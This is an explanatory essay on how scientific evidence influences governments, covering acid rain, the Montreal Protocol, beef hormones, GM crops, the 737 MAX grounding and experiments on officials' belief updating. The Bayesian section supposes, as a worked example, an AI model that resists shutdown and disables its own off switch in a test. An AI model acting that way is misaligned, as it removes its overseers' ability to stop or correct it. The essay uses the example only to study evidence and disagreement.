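Governments accepted the model partly because they could check it. Grennfelt and colleagues note that IIASA was open about its calculations and that countries could re-examine the data before negotiating. Industry groups still criticised its priorities. The model may have had only a limited effect on the final numbers. Germany, for example, had announced its own 84% cut in November 1993, so the protocol mostly recorded what it already planned to do. The calculations probably mattered more for countries that had not yet decided, because they gave each one a reason why its share differed from its neighbour's.

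### The ozone layer, from hypothesis to treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were a threat to it. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone:

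Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

| Date | Step | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Laboratory chemistry and calculations |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans | No measured loss of ozone |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without limits on CFCs | Models that predict a slow loss |
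| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe loss over Antarctica | A large loss with no agreed cause |
| 1986 | Joint international assessment | CFCs accumulating fast, Antarctica unexplained |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol, halving CFCs by 1999 | Rival explanations for Antarctica |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel report | CFCs blamed for Antarctica, losses found in the north |
| June 1990 | London amendments, ending CFCs by 2000 | Broad agreement on the cause |

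Early predictions of ozone loss gave politicians little guidance. In 1976 America's National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7% of ozone would eventually be lost. Its estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4% in 1984. Different countries and agencies published separate assessments, so a government could choose the one that suited it. The joint assessment of 1986 reduced that problem. About 150 scientists from several countries wrote it, and its sponsors included NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the European Commission.

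Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had meanwhile found that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted the drop, and NASA's satellite data soon confirmed it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or solar activity.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while an American research aircraft was still making flights through the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. About two weeks after the signing, the aircraft's scientists reported that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO in the reactions above) was highest. The US Senate approved the treaty on 14 March 1988, one day before the Ozone Trends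 Panel, a NASA-led group of more than 100 scientists, announced its findings.

Governments promised to halve CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss, and promised to end them afterwards. The hole may still have made negotiators more willing to act in 1987, even if they kept it out of the talks. The later evidence had a clearer effect, helping to move governments from halving CFCs to ending them.

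Halving CFC emissions would also not have stopped the gases from accumulating. In the late 1980s, the air contained about 450 parts per trillion of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, and the level was rising by about 18 a year. The gas lasts roughly 100 years, so about 1% of it, or 4.5 parts, broke down each year. Emissions must therefore have been adding about 22.5 parts a year, the sum of the rise and the loss. Half of that is about 11, which is still more than 4.5. Emissions would have had to fall by 80% to keep the level steady.

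In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, a related chemical, by 2000, and the solvent methyl chloroform by 2005 (ECOLEX, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). They kept the "ultimate objective" of eliminating these substances in the treaty's introduction and added a reference to the "developmental needs of developing countries" (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*, 1990).

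### Why China and India waited

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used very little CFC per person, and rich countries had caused nearly all of the damage. But both governments wanted many more households to own refrigerators, and the cheapest ones used CFCs. If they had stayed outside the treaty, their growing industries could eventually have cancelled out much of what its members achieved.

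The Protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India also wanted money and access to the substitute technologies, which a few Western companies controlled. The London meeting created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million "if other major consumers joined". The Fund's executive committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries, so donors alone cannot outvote the recipients.

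China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both joined before the London Amendment took effect on 10 August 1992 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010) attributes the Protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the rules on technology transfer.

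The scientific evidence had become much stronger by early 1988, yet China and India stayed out of the Protocol until rich countries agreed to pay. In the decision rule from the first section, the Fund lowered the cost C, while the probability p was no longer the main obstacle. Members had also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out more expensive. China and India may have exaggerated their reluctance to get a better offer, but donors took their threat to stay out seriously enough to tie money to their accession.

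### Why some assessments influence governments

A group of researchers, many of them at Harvard, used cases like these to study when scientific assessments change policy. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, argue that it depends on three judgements that an audience makes about an assessment. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, use the same terms:

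- **Salience** is relevance to a decision the audience has to make.
- **Credibility** is whether the audience believes the science.
- **Legitimacy** is whether the audience thinks the process was fair and took its interests and values into account.

Different audiences can judge the same report differently. The three qualities can also conflict, because including more governments may make an assessment fairer but slower and less exact. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) ask in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* how designers of an assessment can increase its influence, which assumes that the process matters as well as the findings.

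The British case supports them best. Norwegian researchers and the three academies reached much the same conclusion about fish, but only the academies' programme had British scientists in charge and British industry's backing. EMEP's second centre, in Moscow, made it harder for Soviet officials to dismiss the tables as Western propaganda. West Germany fits less well, because its government acted on a theory about forests that its own advisers doubted. There, salience to voters seems to have made up for weak credibility. The account also risks being circular, since a researcher who already knows that a report succeeded can easily conclude that its readers found it credible.

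Some economists and legal scholars argue that governments agreed to end CFCs because the benefits far exceeded the costs, which would have been reason enough even without a fair process. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the country had acted alone, the estimated benefits would have been about 65 times the cost.

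The behaviour of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fits both explanations. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company promised to stop making CFCs altogether. No substitute became cheaper in those three weeks, so the new evidence very probably caused the change. But DuPont was already working on substitutes that it expected to sell at higher prices, and a company without them might have opposed cuts for longer.

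The argument from cheap substitutes also has a timing problem. In 1987 nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs in most refrigerators, and DuPont had cut back its search for one in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. Companies invested heavily once the Protocol guaranteed them a market. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, reported that it spent about $1 million to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and saved about $4 million. The treaty therefore helped create the low costs that supposedly explain it, although the EPA's estimate suggests that the United States would have gained even if costs had been much higher.

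By 1992 the science and the costs both gave governments reason to phase out CFCs faster. NASA reported high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern hemisphere that February, and substitutes were becoming available sooner than expected. In Copenhagen in November, the Protocol's members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996, four years earlier than planned.

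## 1989 to 2019: beef hormones, modified crops and the Boeing 737 MAX

Joint scientific assessments helped governments strengthen the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In the same years, Europe and the United States disagreed over growth hormones in beef, and later over genetically modified crops. Scientists studied both questions for decades at public expense, but the two sides kept roughly the same positions. In March 2019, much less evidence, the recorded paths of two flights, led Canada to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in about six hours.

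### Hormones in beef

American farmers give growth hormones to about two-thirds of their cattle, which then gain weight faster on less feed. Three of the six hormones in dispute, including oestradiol, occur naturally in animals, and the other three are synthetic. The European Community began to restrict them in 1981. Its ban on meat from treated animals took full effect on 1 January 1989, for both its own farmers and importers.

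The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) traces the ban partly to a scandal over another hormone, DES, which the United States also forbids in cattle. Some French veal farmers used DES illegally in the 1970s, and consumers linked it to hormonal problems among Italian adolescents.

In August 1997 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef was not based on a risk assessment, which trade rules require. The WTO's appeal body also ruled against the ban in February 1998, but left the EU free to carry out an assessment. The EU then paid for 17 studies of whether the hormones are toxic or cause cancer, how much of them stays in meat, and how farmers might misuse them.

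In April 1999, before it had reviewed those 17 studies, the EU's veterinary science committee concluded that there was evidence that oestradiol causes cancer. It confirmed this in 2000, and again in 2002 after reviewing them. In 2003 the EU banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally. Four years later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed newer research and saw no reason to revise the earlier opinions. It found convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat get more of certain cancers, but wrote that any contribution from hormone residues was "currently unknown".

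| Question | EU position | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Is oestradiol in beef dangerous? | It may cause cancer, and no safe level can be set | Not at the levels that good practice leaves in meat |
| What about the other five hormones? | Too little data to estimate the risk | Decades of use and many reviews show that they are safe |
| What were the 17 studies? | Part of a thorough risk assessment | Research to fill gaps, and no risk assessment |

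European scientists did not all agree with the EU's committee. A conference that the Commission itself organised in 1995 found no evidence of a health risk from natural growth-promoting hormones. In October 1999 a British government committee criticised the EU opinion in a review that the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service called "devastating". The USDA promotes American farm exports, so its description carries little weight, but the criticism itself came from inside the EU. Britain's minister was also the only agriculture minister to vote to end the ban that year. Washington left British goods off its list of retaliatory tariffs because of that vote, so Britain's position also served its own interests.

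Officials could even agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about the ban. George Lucier, an American toxicologist who advised the 1997 panel, suggested that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that hormone-treated beef might cause one of those cases. The EU then had roughly 190 million women, which implies about 190 cases over their lifetimes. Governments could reasonably differ over whether a one-in-a-million risk is negligible or 190 avoidable cancers are unacceptable. Lucier's estimate was an opinion rather than a study result, and the appeal body gave it little weight.

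From July 1999 the United States charged 100% tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, including Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. In October 2008 the WTO's appeal body let the United States keep its tariffs and the EU keep its ban on hormone-treated beef. The two sides then stopped trying to settle the science and signed a deal in May 2009. The EU let in 20,000 tonnes a year of hormone-free beef duty-free, and later 45,000, while the United States gave up its tariffs in stages. When American ranchers complained that Australia and Uruguay were filling the quota, the EU reserved most of it for American beef in 2019 but kept the ban.

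### Modified crops

The European Commission has funded research on genetically modified organisms since the 1980s. In a 2010 review of more than 130 projects involving over 500 research groups, it concluded that these organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Yet European governments had approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, a delay that a WTO panel ruled unlawful in 2006.

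In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported that rats fed NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, developed large mammary tumours and died early. "GM Study Declared Unsound", in *The Scientist*, reports that EFSA decided within about ten weeks that the work did not meet acceptable scientific standards. The journal retracted the paper in 2013.

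Séralini had put only ten rats of each sex in each group, while international guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50. His strain of rat also often develops tumours in old age. If 30% of the females get tumours whatever they eat, the chance that six or more in a group of ten do so is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), for k = 6 to 10

or about 4.7%. Séralini compared nine treated groups of each sex with a single control group. The chance that at least one of the nine looks this alarming is 1 − 0.953^9, or about 35%. In a group of 50, an equally high share of tumours would come up by luck less than once in 10,000 trials.

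The EU paid for much more careful trials through two projects, GRACE and G-TwYST. Their policy brief, *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), describes both projects, and the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, gives the results of G-TwYST.

| Study | Maize | Length | Share of diet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Séralini, 2012 | NK603, with and without Roundup | 2 years | 11 to 33% | Tumours and early deaths, later retracted |
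| GRACE | MON810, which resists insects | Four trials of 90 days and one of a year | Up to 33% | No harm found |
| G-TwYST, 2014 to 2018 | NK603, with and without Roundup | Two trials of 90 days and one of up to 2 years | 11 to 33%, and up to 50% in one short trial | No effects from the maize |

Some critics accepted this. Testbiotech's *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence* (2018), from a German group that opposes much of the industry, acknowledges that the rats showed no clear signs of harm. It adds that G-TwYST used a different strain of rat from Séralini's and that the debate about how to assess such crops continues. GMWatch's *Eating GM maize sprayed with Roundup increased death rate* (2019) claims that male rats fed the sprayed maize died sooner and that the researchers covered this up, but GMWatch took the finding from the researchers' own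 published paper. The researchers' main comparison showed no significant difference in deaths among the five feeding groups, and a trial that measures hundreds of things in both sexes will produce some differences by chance.

Séralini's flawed study influenced more governments than the sound studies did. Within about two months of its publication, Russia suspended imports of NK603 and Kenya banned imports of all modified food. Kenya kept its ban until October 2022, almost nine years after the retraction, and lifted it during a severe drought. No EU government changed its policy on modified crops because of G-TwYST. Since 2013 the EU had required companies to run a 90-day rat trial on each new modified crop. The G-TwYST researchers concluded that such trials add little unless other tests have already pointed to a problem, but the Commission kept the requirement.

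G-TwYST had several of the qualities that Clark, Mitchell and their colleagues associate with influential assessments. It followed international test standards, and according to CORDIS, critics and other outsiders could take part in planning the work and interpreting the results. But no decision depended on it. The EU already allowed imports of NK603 for food and animal feed, so a reassuring result could not open the market to it.

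### Why so many studies changed so little

The two sides disagreed about what to do when evidence is incomplete. American officials asked for evidence that hormone-treated beef harms people, found none that convinced them, and let farmers keep using the hormones. European officials followed the precautionary principle, which supports protective action before there is complete proof of a risk. They therefore saw EFSA's "currently unknown" as a reason to keep the ban, while American officials saw it as a reason to lift it. Further studies could have ended the argument only by removing the uncertainty, which the 17 studies failed to do.

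Europeans also had recent reason to distrust official reassurance. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from herds with "mad cow" disease was safe. In March 1996 they announced that the disease was probably linked to a fatal human brain disease. The first shiploads of genetically modified American soya reached Europe later that year. For people who expected officials to call a food safe whether or not it was, such a statement was almost no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

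Europe also had trade reasons for the ban. It had large beef surpluses in the 1980s, and its farmers feared cheaper imports. But the ban also denied those farmers a way to cut their own costs. The duty-free quota for American beef is weaker evidence against a purely protectionist motive, because 45,000 tonnes is less than 1% of the beef that Europeans eat. Protectionism probably made the ban easier to keep, without being the whole reason for it.

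Many objections were never about health. European officials also defended the hormone ban on grounds of animal welfare and meat quality. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of modified crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, and 17 countries and parts of two others did so. Most of them kept feeding their livestock imported soya, the bulk of it modified. They probably would not have done so if they had thought such crops poisonous, so even a perfect feeding trial would not have addressed their objections.

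### National habits or particular cases?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, offers a broader explanation in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. She argues that each country has its own "civic epistemology", meaning the established ways its people test claims before basing public decisions on them. Americans expect interested parties to fight over the evidence in hearings and courts, and trust formal, preferably numerical, analysis. Britons rely more on experienced people with a record of public service. Germans want expert bodies that represent the main institutions and viewpoints and reach agreement among themselves.

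On this view, a study that satisfies an American court may not convince a German commission, even if the commission finds no mistake in it. The three countries also framed the subject differently. Americans asked whether a particular product was safe, which is the question a rat trial is best suited to answer. Britons worried about the process of genetic modification, and many Germans saw a government programme that needed political control.

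Jasanoff's account explains why the same report has different effects in different places, but it is hard to test because a careful observer can usually find a national habit that fits the outcome. It also doesn't easily explain Britain, where in the late 1990s officials thought hormone-treated beef was acceptable but the public fiercely opposed modified food. The same national habits produced both reactions, so differences between the products must also have mattered.

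A popular, cruder version of the idea is that Europe is cautious and America is bold. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tested this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They worried that earlier scholars had generalised from famous disputes, so they collected 11,992 entries from 403 published lists of risks, merged duplicates, dropped unsuitable entries, and drew 100 at random from the 2,878 that remained. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equal or impossible to compare. They weighted each score by their confidence in it.

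The weighted average was +0.04 and the unweighted average −0.02, neither significantly different from zero. Europe was stricter throughout the period on 11 risks and the United States on nine. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, and most of Europe's gain came after about 1990. Over the whole period, the weighted average changed by 0.06, equivalent to three of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

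The method has weaknesses that make a result of zero more likely. The team counted missing information as a tie, and found no information on regulation for 12 risks. It compared written rules, not their enforcement, and gave trivial risks as much weight as deadly ones. Even so, a general European preference for caution should have produced a clearer difference.

In *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel argues that since the mid-1980s voters on each side of the Atlantic have changed which risks they will accept. He and Hammitt's team may both be right, since the disputes that reach the WTO involve a small and unusual selection of the risks that governments regulate. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book by members of Hammitt's team, which found that each side applies precaution selectively. For example, in 1999 American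 regulators turned away blood donors who had spent six months or more in Britain during the mad cow epidemic, years before doctors reported a case of infection through a transfusion.

The count undermines any forecast that relies on national character alone, because knowing that a government is European barely helps predict whether it will be the stricter one on a risk picked at random. It does not refute Jasanoff, who wrote about how countries come to accept knowledge rather than how strict they are.

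### Three days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when it calculates that the plane is about to stall. MCAS pushed the nose down more than two dozen times as the pilots tried to pull it up. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, calculated that without a fix there would be about 15 such crashes over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. No country grounded the plane. The FAA let it fly while Boeing rewrote the software, and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS controlled.

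On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

| Date | Who acted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Two new planes of one model had crashed during take-off |
| 12 March | European Union | Precaution |
| 13 March, 11:45 a.m. in Ottawa | Canada | The two flight paths were similar |
| 13 March, about 2:30 p.m. in Washington | United States | Refined flight data and evidence from the wreckage |

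China's regulator acted within 20 hours. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes the regulator as saying that the accidents had "some degree of similarity" and that it had zero tolerance for safety hazards. China was in a trade war with the United States at the time, but industry insiders told Zhou and Lu of the *South China Morning Post* that the decision came from a risk-averse culture. Chinese airlines flew more of these planes than any other country's, so the order was expensive for China too.

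Canadian officials wanted more evidence before acting. Global News' *Canada grounded Boeing MAX-8s after chance encounter led to new data* draws on nearly 800 pages of internal documents. On 12 March the official in charge of safety wrote, "Need facts to act and we have no facts". Staff prepared three speeches for the transport minister, Marc Garneau: one to keep the plane flying, one to allow it under conditions, and one to ground it.

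The facts came from Aireon, a company with receivers on 66 satellites. Modern airliners continuously broadcast their GPS position and their height. A ground station in Ethiopia had picked up only the first two minutes of the flight, but Aireon's satellites recorded more of it, Claims Journal (2019) reports. Two employees of Canada's air traffic control company heard about the data by chance at a conference in Europe, and Canadian officials received it at about 6 a.m. on 13 March. They compared the plane's course and changes in height with those of the Lion Air flight. Airliners normally climb steadily after take-off, but both of these planes had repeatedly dropped and climbed again.

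Garneau called the similarity inconclusive but enough to cross a threshold. In Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau statement regarding restricting airspace to Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), he said it was "too soon" to link the two accidents directly. To act, he needed to know only that a shared cause had become much more likely, not what the cause was.

The American decision is harder to interpret. Aireon's chief executive told PaxEx.Aero that the FAA had received the data on Monday 11 March, two days before it grounded the planes. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the first satellite data was not refined enough to support a grounding, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites the refined track and new evidence from the wreckage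 about how the crew had configured the plane. The configuration mattered because MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted.

By then, more than 50 countries had grounded the plane, and Canada had just joined them. Garneau later told a parliamentary committee that his officials had informed the FAA of their decision and that the Americans followed about two hours later. Political pressure and better data therefore reached Washington on the same day, and nobody can fully separate their effects. Canada's case is clearer evidence, because its three draft speeches show that the decision was still open the day before the data arrived.

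Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the plane sooner. A government inspector's report, described by MarketBeat (2023), mentions an unfinished estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance of an accident in the two days between Aireon's delivery and the American order would be about 1%. Managers did not review the estimate because they were waiting for detailed flight data. NBC San Diego reports that the inspector saw waiting for such data as the agency's usual practice, which counts against the suspicion that it delayed only to protect Boeing.

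### What the flight data had that the rat trials lacked

All four governments were asking whether the second plane had crashed for the same reason as the first. None thought more crashes might be acceptable, and no one objected to the 737 MAX over culture or land use. In the food disputes, health was one question among several, and answering it did not settle the others.

The flight data could also help show whether the two crashes shared a cause. Suppose a plane with the MCAS fault has an 80% chance of leaving a track like Lion Air's, and a plane that crashes for some other reason has a 4% chance. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an official who had put the chance of a shared cause at 25% should raise it to about 87%. This calculation is possible only because investigators already had the Lion Air track and knew much about what had produced it, whereas after the first crash regulators had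 no similar track to compare with the strange flight path.

Feeding trials are much worse at detecting rare harms than common ones. If a food caused one extra cancer in every 10,000 animals, a group of 100 rats would show no extra cancer 99% of the time. A safe food would show none either, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Toxicologists usually get around this by giving animals very large doses of a chemical, but a rat cannot live on maize alone, and the G-TwYST diets never contained more than 50% maize. The trials were good evidence against Séralini's claim of widespread tumours, but they could do little to reassure someone who still worried about a rare or slow effect.

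Grounding a plane is also legally easy to undo, though it can be expensive. Garneau and Elwell could both order a halt while investigators worked, without declaring the plane defective. The halt lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Sawt Beirut International. A European minister could in theory have lifted the hormone ban and later restored it, but lifting it would have meant telling voters that a food their government had banned for years was safe.

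Before grounding the 737 MAX, the FAA (2019) told airlines it would act "if the data indicates the need to do so". The statement was vague, but it committed the agency to act on a kind of evidence that others could also obtain. The EU made its ban on five of the hormones provisional until it had more complete information, but never specified a result that would end the ban.

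## 2015 to 2024: how officials respond to evidence in experiments

When a government changes its position after a study appears, it is hard to show that the study caused the change, because an election, a falling price or pressure from an ally may have come around the same time. Experiments get around this by randomly choosing which evidence each official sees. Since about 2015, researchers have run them on mayors, aid staff, local politicians and city departments. On average, officials learned from research on uncontroversial subjects, but many misread figures that conflicted with their politics.

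### One report, three conclusions

Bayes' rule tells a reader how far a new result should change a probability. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose three governments each think there is a 10% chance that a new AI model will resist being shut down in ordinary use. That means odds of 1 to 9, which is the probability that it will resist divided by the probability that it won't. A laboratory then reports that the model disabled its own off switch during a test.

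| Government | Chance of the report if the danger is real | Chance of the report if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 8% |

A hosts the laboratory and knows its methods. For A, odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. B is A's rival and suspects that the laboratory would publish something alarming in any case. Officials in C find the report slightly reassuring, because they think that laboratories mostly catch such faults where monitoring is good, and that a developer with good monitoring will repair the model before release. All three apply the rule correctly, yet A ends with more than four times C's probability. American and Soviet seismologists disagreed in this way in 1959, when they used different formulas to estimate explosive yields from the same seismic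 waves.

B can reach a ratio near 1 without being sure that the laboratory is dishonest. Let h be the probability that the laboratory reports honestly, and suppose that a dishonest one would publish an alarming report 90% of the time, whatever the truth. With A's figures for an honest laboratory, the ratio is

[0.5h + 0.9(1 − h)] ÷ [0.1h + 0.9(1 − h)]

This gives 3 if h, the probability that the laboratory is honest, is 90%, 1.4 if h is 50%, and 1.1 if h is 20%. Officials who put h at 50% should therefore raise their estimate only from 10% to about 13%. A bigger test by the same laboratory would barely change their estimate, because they doubt its honesty, not its sample size. A shared evaluation can raise h, since B can check the work. A report is also more convincing when it hurts the laboratory's own side. For example, the head of Britain's electricity board changed his advice on acid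 rain at his own company's expense.

Governments seldom have a single number such as 10% in mind. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that the main uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. An observer knows that one of the six sides has a star and cannot rule out stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and the observer has no good reason to choose a figure in between. Similarly, a government might start with a range of 2% to 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would change that range to 9% to 68%. Both ends rise, but the range becomes about twice as wide, which gives officials more to argue about.

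### When more tests do not bring agreement

Repeated results can close a gap between governments that differ only in how strongly they react to each one. Two governments that start at 10% will both be above 99% after ten independent results, even if one gives each result a ratio of 5 and the other a ratio of 2. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who agree on which events are possible, and who watch the same growing record of data, will eventually make almost identical predictions about future data.

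Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that agreement about the underlying question is much more fragile. Earlier theorists had usually assumed that people know how often each result would occur if a claim were true and if it were false. In practice people are unsure of this, and even a very small doubt, depending on its form, can leave them disagreeing widely however much data they see.

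Suppose that after many thousands of tests, everyone accepts that a model resists shutdown in 60% of them. Governments can still disagree about how likely that rate would be from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. Officials in A think it is five times likelier from a dangerous model. Officials in B think that artificial test scenarios push harmless models into resisting as often as dangerous ones. Another thousand tests would make the 60% figure more exact, but nobody disputes it, so A's ratio stays at 5 and B's at 1. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because both governments expect the next test to show resistance with a probability of 60%, even though they still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

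To make progress, the two governments would need to run the test on models that both already know to be safe or unsafe. The explosions of 1988 gave seismologists a similar check, because they could compare the results of their formulas with measurements made next to the bomb.

Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates, those estimates must be the same. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper that discusses the theorem, notes that it is doubtful that people start from the same probabilities, and that honest estimates are hard to share. Both problems are worse between rival governments, which have different histories and good reasons to hide what they think.

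Governments may also expect too much from joint testing. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) reports an experiment in which people with different starting beliefs expected new information to bring the other person closer to their own view. Bayes' rule supports that expectation. If A starts at 50% and B at 10%, and both accept the figures in A's row of the table, A should expect a test to raise B to about 15% on average. B should expect the same test to lower A to about 42%, so each can sincerely welcome it as a way to persuade the other. But participants also paid too little attention to how informative the data would be. Officials who think this way will expect a weak test to persuade a rival almost as well as a strong one.

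### Officials as readers of research

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. They recruited the officials at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and could then offer lottery tickets to learn what one real trial had found. Most would have received the finding however many tickets they offered, so the results are not limited to the most curious officials.

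On average, officials put about two-thirds of the weight on their own guess and one-third on the trial's result. An official who had expected test scores to rise by 0.4 standard deviations and then read about a gain of 0.1 would then expect a gain of about 0.3. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured good news or findings that confirmed their views.

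Officials' responses varied widely around the averages. About 28% ignored the finding and 15% moved in the wrong direction, though some of this is rounding, since they could answer only in steps of 0.1. Officials also gave too little extra weight to large trials. A trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. If reliability depended only on sample size, the Colombian finding should have counted 10.9 times as much as the Jamaican one, relative to an official's earlier guess, but it counted 1.8 times as much.

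Officials in Brazil gave the same weight to trials from rich and developing countries, but Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and school districts preferred studies from places like their own. They also preferred larger studies, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies, which are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect. Local relevance could matter for AI too, since an official in Nairobi may reasonably ask what an English-language test run in London shows about a model that Kenyans use in Swahili.

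For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of cash grants and school meals on enrolment. They then saw invented study results, better or worse than they had expected, with narrow, wide or no margins of error.

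The participants reacted more to good news than to bad, but the evidence for this bias is uncertain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new data and 1 means adopting it completely, the average response was about 0.17 higher for good news. Only 55% of answers fell between 0 and 1, however, and when Vivalt and Coville used only those answers, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The Brazilian experiment found no such difference.

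Vivalt and Coville also found that people paid too little attention to margins of error, although this result again varied with the method. They calculated that after six typical studies, a participant would expect an enrolment gain of 4.5 percentage points when the correct answer was 4.1. More worryingly, the participant would be overconfident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers did, even though they knew less about the programmes.

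Uncertainty did affect how participants allocated money. In another part of the survey, they divided real funds, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide margins of error reduced the share for cash grants by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for more research by 5.7. Participants also updated their beliefs more in line with Bayes' rule when they saw the size of a study rather than the equivalent margin of error. A testing institute could easily apply this by stating, next to each result, how many times it ran the test.

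### When the figures touch politics

Minimum wages divide political parties more often than nursery programmes or school meals do. For *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri showed staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry a table of numbers. Some staff judged from it whether a skin cream worked. Others saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether minimum wages reduce poverty. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2015*, 65% of the bank's own staff read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, and 45% did when it was about wages. The two groups were presumably equally good with numbers, so the subject must have caused most of the gap.

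In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) ran similar experiments with 954 Danish local politicians. Each politician compared figures for two suppliers of a public service, such as two schools, and said which performed better, a question with only one correct answer. When the labels showed that one supplier was public and the other private, politicians were wrong more often if the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatisation. The same pattern appeared for rehabilitation after surgery and for road maintenance, and ordinary voters behaved similarly, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*.

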